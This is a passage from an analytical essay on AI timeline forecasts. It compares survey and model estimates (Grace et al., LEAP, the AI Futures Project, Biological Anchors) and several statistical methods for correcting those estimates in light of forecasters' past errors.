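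Conditional forecasts could isolate the effect of money. Forecasters would give one estimate for a budget that stays the same and another for a budget that grows tenfold. If the estimate for the actual budget proved right, any error in their overall forecast would come from misjudging spending. Asking separately whether AI can do each task and whether people routinely use it for that task would isolate the effect of institutions.

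Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a measure that would bear on her disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. A figure close to one would mean that experiments, factories and institutions were holding AI back, while ten or more would mean they were not.

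We could have an answer on robots much sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil, who doesn't expect full automation until about 2040, thinks AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. If he is right, the 2016 forecast for laundry will have been only five or six years too early, a much smaller error than the same researchers made on theorems.

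## How much past errors should change timeline estimates

Nobody can score a forecast of when AI will match people at all their work, because that hasn't happened yet. The closest evidence is how similar forecasters did on questions that have resolved. There are at least four ways to use that record to correct a timeline estimate, and depending on the method, the same estimate can move by almost nothing or by nearly twenty years.

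### Current estimates

Published dates run from 2027 to 2116, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Forecasters | What AI must be able to do | Latest estimate | Previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | 2047 | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 2164 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | All mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | None |
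| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | All mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo, the earliest) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Not comparable |

The researchers' dates are the years when their combined forecast reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues found that the date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in 2023. The date for occupations went from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and then to 2116 in 2023. The dates also depend on how analysts fit and combine people's answers, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

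LEAP's question describes a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The experts' 50% date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. Someone with exactly those views would therefore give it a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%). Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% forecast for 2050 and their 75% forecast for 2065, so their unconditional date is about 2057.

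The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier and have moved a lot. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give it up, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, at which point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

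LEAP and the AI Futures Project both make forecasts about work done on a screen, so differing definitions can't explain why their dates are more than twenty years apart. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often disagree just as sharply.

### Trusting the forecasters who were less surprised

Under Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies their trust in each group by the probability that group gave to what happened. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI outcomes: 2.3 times as high for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. These ratios multiply to about 65, so a reader who had trusted the two groups equally would now give the experts 98.5% of the weight.

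That calculation treats the outcomes as four independent events. If they all reflected one surprise, only one typical ratio should count, which is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8. That would give the experts 74% of the weight. The outcomes were closely related, so the right figure is probably nearer 2.8 than 65.

Giving the experts more weight than the superforecasters changes long-range forecasts less than one might expect. Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 9%. Weighting the groups equally gives 5%, weighting the experts 2.8 times as heavily gives about 7%, and weighting them 65 times as heavily gives just under 9%. No weighting can produce more than 9%. Both groups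 erred in the same direction on AI, and reweighting can't correct an error they share.

The result also depends on which questions are included. Over all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. On climate technology, for example, both groups expected too much, and the experts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts, so their error is little evidence against the AI experts, but it is a reason not to trust forecasters more simply because they are experts.

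Trusting experts more because of the 2022 tournament would now move a forecast for AI up to three years later, even though past forecasts underestimated progress. In 2022 the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but in LEAP the superforecasters have the earlier date, 2047 against the experts' 2050.

Forecasters can apply the same rule within a single model. Lifland and colleagues simulate many possible futures, so they can discard the ones that don't match what has happened. Based on METR's report on Anthropic, they estimate that AI has sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the simulations that match the new estimate gives a median arrival date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

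That means discarding more than 96% of the simulations and relying on the few extreme ones remaining, which nobody had much reason to check carefully. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later again. They treat the surprise partly as a sign that the model is wrong, and have looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

### Rescaling by pace

Another approach is to write down a detailed scenario and later measure how fast events are moving compared with it. If events are moving at 0.65 times the scenario's speed, the remaining steps should take 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as long as the scenario predicted.

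The AI Futures Project did this with *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the step from automated programming to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so that step would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The forecasters then moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and in AI companies' workforces to slow. But neither author adopted the rescaled dates as a personal forecast. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

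The pace varies a lot across individual predictions. Using their median, 0.84, would end the period in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029. The pace also changes over time. By August, the authors put it at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and at a steady 0.75 the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

A pace below 1 relative to the AI 2027 scenario doesn't show that the forecasters expected too much. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as closer to an 80th-percentile case for speed than to the team's median. Lifland, another co-author, then had a median of 2030 for AI that could replace programmers, about three years later than in the scenario. Events needed to run at only about 0.4 of the scenario's pace to match his median, so the actual pace of 0.65 was faster than his median implied.

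Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, offers a similar correction for predictions by the leaders of AI companies. Over the past year and a half, it would have worked well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months, which is between a third of the promised pace and the full pace. The same correction wouldn't have worked for self-driving cars, because the million robotaxis Elon Musk promised are still almost entirely missing six years after his target date.

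Rescaling goes most wrong when it applies the pace on one kind of task to another. In 2025, LEAP's experts expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath at the end of 2030, more than five years away. Todd puts the score at 94% by September 2026, just over a year after the forecast. Dividing the experts' other waiting times by the same factor, more than four, would bring their 2050 forecast forward to about 2032. But most of the occupations in LEAP's definition involve work that, unlike FrontierMath answers, a computer can't check. The experts' forecast for robotaxis' share of trips, by contrast, may prove too high.

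### Correcting each domain separately

It makes sense to correct mathematics forecasts with the mathematics record and robot forecasts with the robot record. The trouble is that some domains have very few resolved forecasts, so their average error is mostly luck. Statisticians deal with this by pulling each domain's average toward the overall average, and pulling small samples further. This is called shrinkage:

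corrected error = (n × d + k × a) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of forecasts in the domain, d is their average error, a is the average error across all domains, and k sets how strongly the formula pulls d toward a. If k is 5, a domain with five forecasts ends up halfway between its own average and the overall one.

The 2016 survey is an example. The error below is the share of tasks AI had achieved by December 2026, counting "probably" verdicts as achieved, minus the share the forecasts implied, in percentage points. A positive error means the researchers underestimated AI.

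| Domain | Tasks | Raw error | Corrected error (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science | 5 | +60 | +36 |
| Images and music | 5 | +40 | +26 |
| Language and speech | 11 | +27 | +23 |
| Robots | 3 | −33 | −5 |
| Games | 8 | −38 | −18 |
| All | 32 | +12.5 | |

Suppose researchers now gave a new batch of mathematics tasks a 40% chance, on average, of being feasible within ten years. Adding the correction would raise that estimate to 76%. If they gave a batch of robot tasks the same 40% chance, the correction would lower it only to 35%.

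The correction for mathematics stays large whatever k is, but the correction for robots goes from −22 points when k is 1 to +2 when k is 10, so even its direction depends on the choice of k. In principle, k should be large when individual tasks are noisy and domains don't differ much. One can in principle estimate it from the data, but five domains are too few to do that well.

Shrinkage doesn't correct for doubtful verdicts either. If only the "yes" verdicts count, the overall error changes from +12.5 points to −16. The tasks within a domain also aren't independent. If the five mathematics and coding tasks amount to two separate surprises, n falls to 2 and the correction falls from 36 points to 26.

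The bigger danger is adjusting forecasts for past errors when the forecasters have already done so. The 2022 respondents' date for AI winning the Putnam mathematics contest was close to correct, so moving it earlier to allow for the 2016 group's error would have made it years too early. LEAP's panelists are also adjusting their forecasts. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

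Those changes are modest, and not everyone has adjusted. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In the 2023 survey, the date for much the same task was 2050. The two surveys may have combined their answers differently, but there's no sign that a year of rapid progress brought the date closer. A correction for mathematics would still have helped there.

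### Extending the trend

If forecasters can't beat a simple rule, one could use the rule instead. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters didn't beat the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. They were, however, much more accurate than educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have ranked at about the third percentile among the participants.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right people did. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. But a rule that predicts the slow-moving price of hydrogen well may not work for AI.

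For AI timelines, the first problem is choosing which trend to extend. LEAP's forecasts for time horizons, for example, matched the slower of two recent trends and soon looked too low. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their field had come during their careers. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, compared with the 24 years they gave for HLMI when asked directly. But 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, so a constant rate was probably too slow.

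Using a trend to predict when AI will reach a milestone also requires knowing what level of the trend corresponds to that milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this some weight but noted that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence.

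When growth is this fast, uncertainty about the revenue threshold affects the date less than the growth rate does. Lowering the threshold from $100 trillion to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only 20 months. Starting from the $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning in autumn 2026, revenue would reach $100 trillion in early 2030 if it grew eightfold a year, as it did early in 2026, and at the end of 2032 if it tripled each year. The main weakness of both dates is that they assume a handful of companies can keep growing this fast until they are as large as today's world economy.

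In August, Lifland and colleagues chose a measure with a clearer endpoint: how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies work. They assume that the gain, this multiple minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so automation would come around May 2028. Requiring a 32-fold speed-up would add less than four months. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date to November 2027.

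This approach has a different weakness. Most of the evidence on speed-ups comes from staff estimating their own, and METR's experiment with early-2025 tools found a slowdown. The November update adds several other extrapolations, which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement gives limited reassurance because most of them use data from one company, Anthropic, over a single year. If Anthropic's recent pace was a temporary burst, they will all be too early.

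### Being right this year and being right about 2050

All four approaches assume that accuracy on near-term questions carries over to distant ones. The tournament tested something close to this by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk that AI causes human extinction. The correlations were all near zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ noticeably in their views of those risks.

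This means that nobody can cite the tournament to say that accurate forecasters believe in a particular level of risk, high or low. Some long-term views may still be better than others. Thirty-eight questions are not many for telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and accuracy on carbon capture questions may be a poor guide to someone's judgement of AI. The participants were also all fairly good, which makes any correlation harder to find. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look again when the 2030 questions resolve, including the one about Bostrom.

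In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI was reaching the ten tasks in her January forecasts 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Applying that speedup mechanically would cut a ten-year wait to about seven years. She declined to use this method to raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes, such as AI taking over AI research.

Her main reason was that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Her results by category support this. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but only roughly on track in organising events. She had given an 80% chance that AI could organise a birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, and by August she couldn't tell whether it could. She had given a 20% chance that it could organise a 100-guest wedding, which was clearly far off, and she thought unreliability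 and poor judgement would be especially damaging there. Running an AI company without people is probably more like organising that wedding than proving theorems.

Her other reason was that people she respects had already thought her January forecasts were too optimistic about AI. Those people underestimated AI progress by more than she did, so they have more reason to update.

### The Biological Anchors forecast

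Cotra also wrote the best-known timeline forecast of the early 2020s, a 2020 report known as *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain and the total computation performed by animal brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated when developers could afford that much computation, with a median of 2053.

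Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the reasoning in Cotra's report held up. AI has improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, as the report assumed, and no radically different approach has replaced the methods of 2020. Cotra's predictions of how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper were close. The report's odder comparisons made little difference because the very high and very low ones cancelled out.

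The main error was in one input, algorithmic progress, which is how much less computation researchers need each year for the same result. Cotra estimated that efficiency improved by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's later data showed about 200%, a tripling. She also left out the increase in how long companies trained each new model. She expected effective computation, which also counts growth in computing power, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

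A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose such an AI needs a trillion times the effective computation available in 2020, and growth stays constant.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

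The first date is earlier than 2053 because Cotra's model let growth slow in later decades. Correcting algorithmic progress alone accounts for nine of the ten years between the first and last rows.

Cotra had based that input mainly on one paper, which measured how much less computation it took to match a 2012 image classifier. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative AI, partly because many researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark, but nobody could yet work directly on an AI that didn't exist. Later research found that measured progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the classifier was an easy one. Even the paper's unadjusted figure would have been far too low.

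Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and warned that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, thought that using single values for uncertain inputs made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

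By 2022, Cotra's own median date had fallen to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI could speed up AI research, and its median was 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

None of the four approaches would have found this mistake as directly as checking Cotra's inputs against data. A reader could have done that within a few years, long before anyone could score the date itself, and would have known which number to change and by how much. But correcting the inputs leaves the rest of the model untested. Nobody knows whether a trillionfold increase is enough, and if it takes a thousand times more, the fully corrected date becomes about three years later. Alexander remarks that 2030 matches what people already believe. That is also a reason for care, because people tend to stop looking for errors once a model gives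 the answer they expected.

### Screen-based and physical targets

LEAP's definition covers mainly non-physical jobs, so the most relevant records are those in language, mathematics and software. Most of the errors there were underestimates, and the correction for mathematics remains after any reasonable amount of shrinkage. This justifies giving trend extrapolation a good deal of weight and treating 2050 as probably too late. But many office jobs are more like planning a wedding than proving a theorem, and hardly any forecasts about such work have been resolved, so trend extrapolation shouldn't get all the weight.

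A reader who wants to combine the LEAP forecast with an extrapolation of recent trends should average probabilities instead of dates. The median LEAP expert's answers imply a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 25%). Suppose someone extending recent trends gives 90%. Equal weights produce 55%, which puts the combined median slightly before 2039. With three-quarters of the weight on LEAP, the chance by 2039 is 37.5%. The result depends heavily on the weights, and the record supports shifting them toward the trends but doesn't establish exactly how far.

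HLMI also requires AI to do every physical task, including the hardest. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of being able to do all the screen-based tasks by 2045 and a 50% chance for the physical ones. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 45%. Evidence that forecasters badly underestimate AI on screen-based tasks might raise the 90% to 99%, but the chance of both would rise only to about 50%. So even a large correction for mathematics should barely change the estimated date for HLMI, unless it also changes the forecast for robots.

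The record on robots gives little reason to change that forecast in either direction, because the correction is close to zero after shrinkage. A cautious reader would leave independent researchers' dates for physical work roughly where they are, but assume later dates than those given by companies that sell robots.

Many forecasters nonetheless now expect AI to master physical tasks sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, even under definitions that include robotics. A change that large makes sense if AI researchers will soon be able to speed up robotics, because underestimating AI progress on computer tasks would then mean underestimating progress in robotics too. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a prediction about what AI will do next, not on forecasters'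 past errors about robots.
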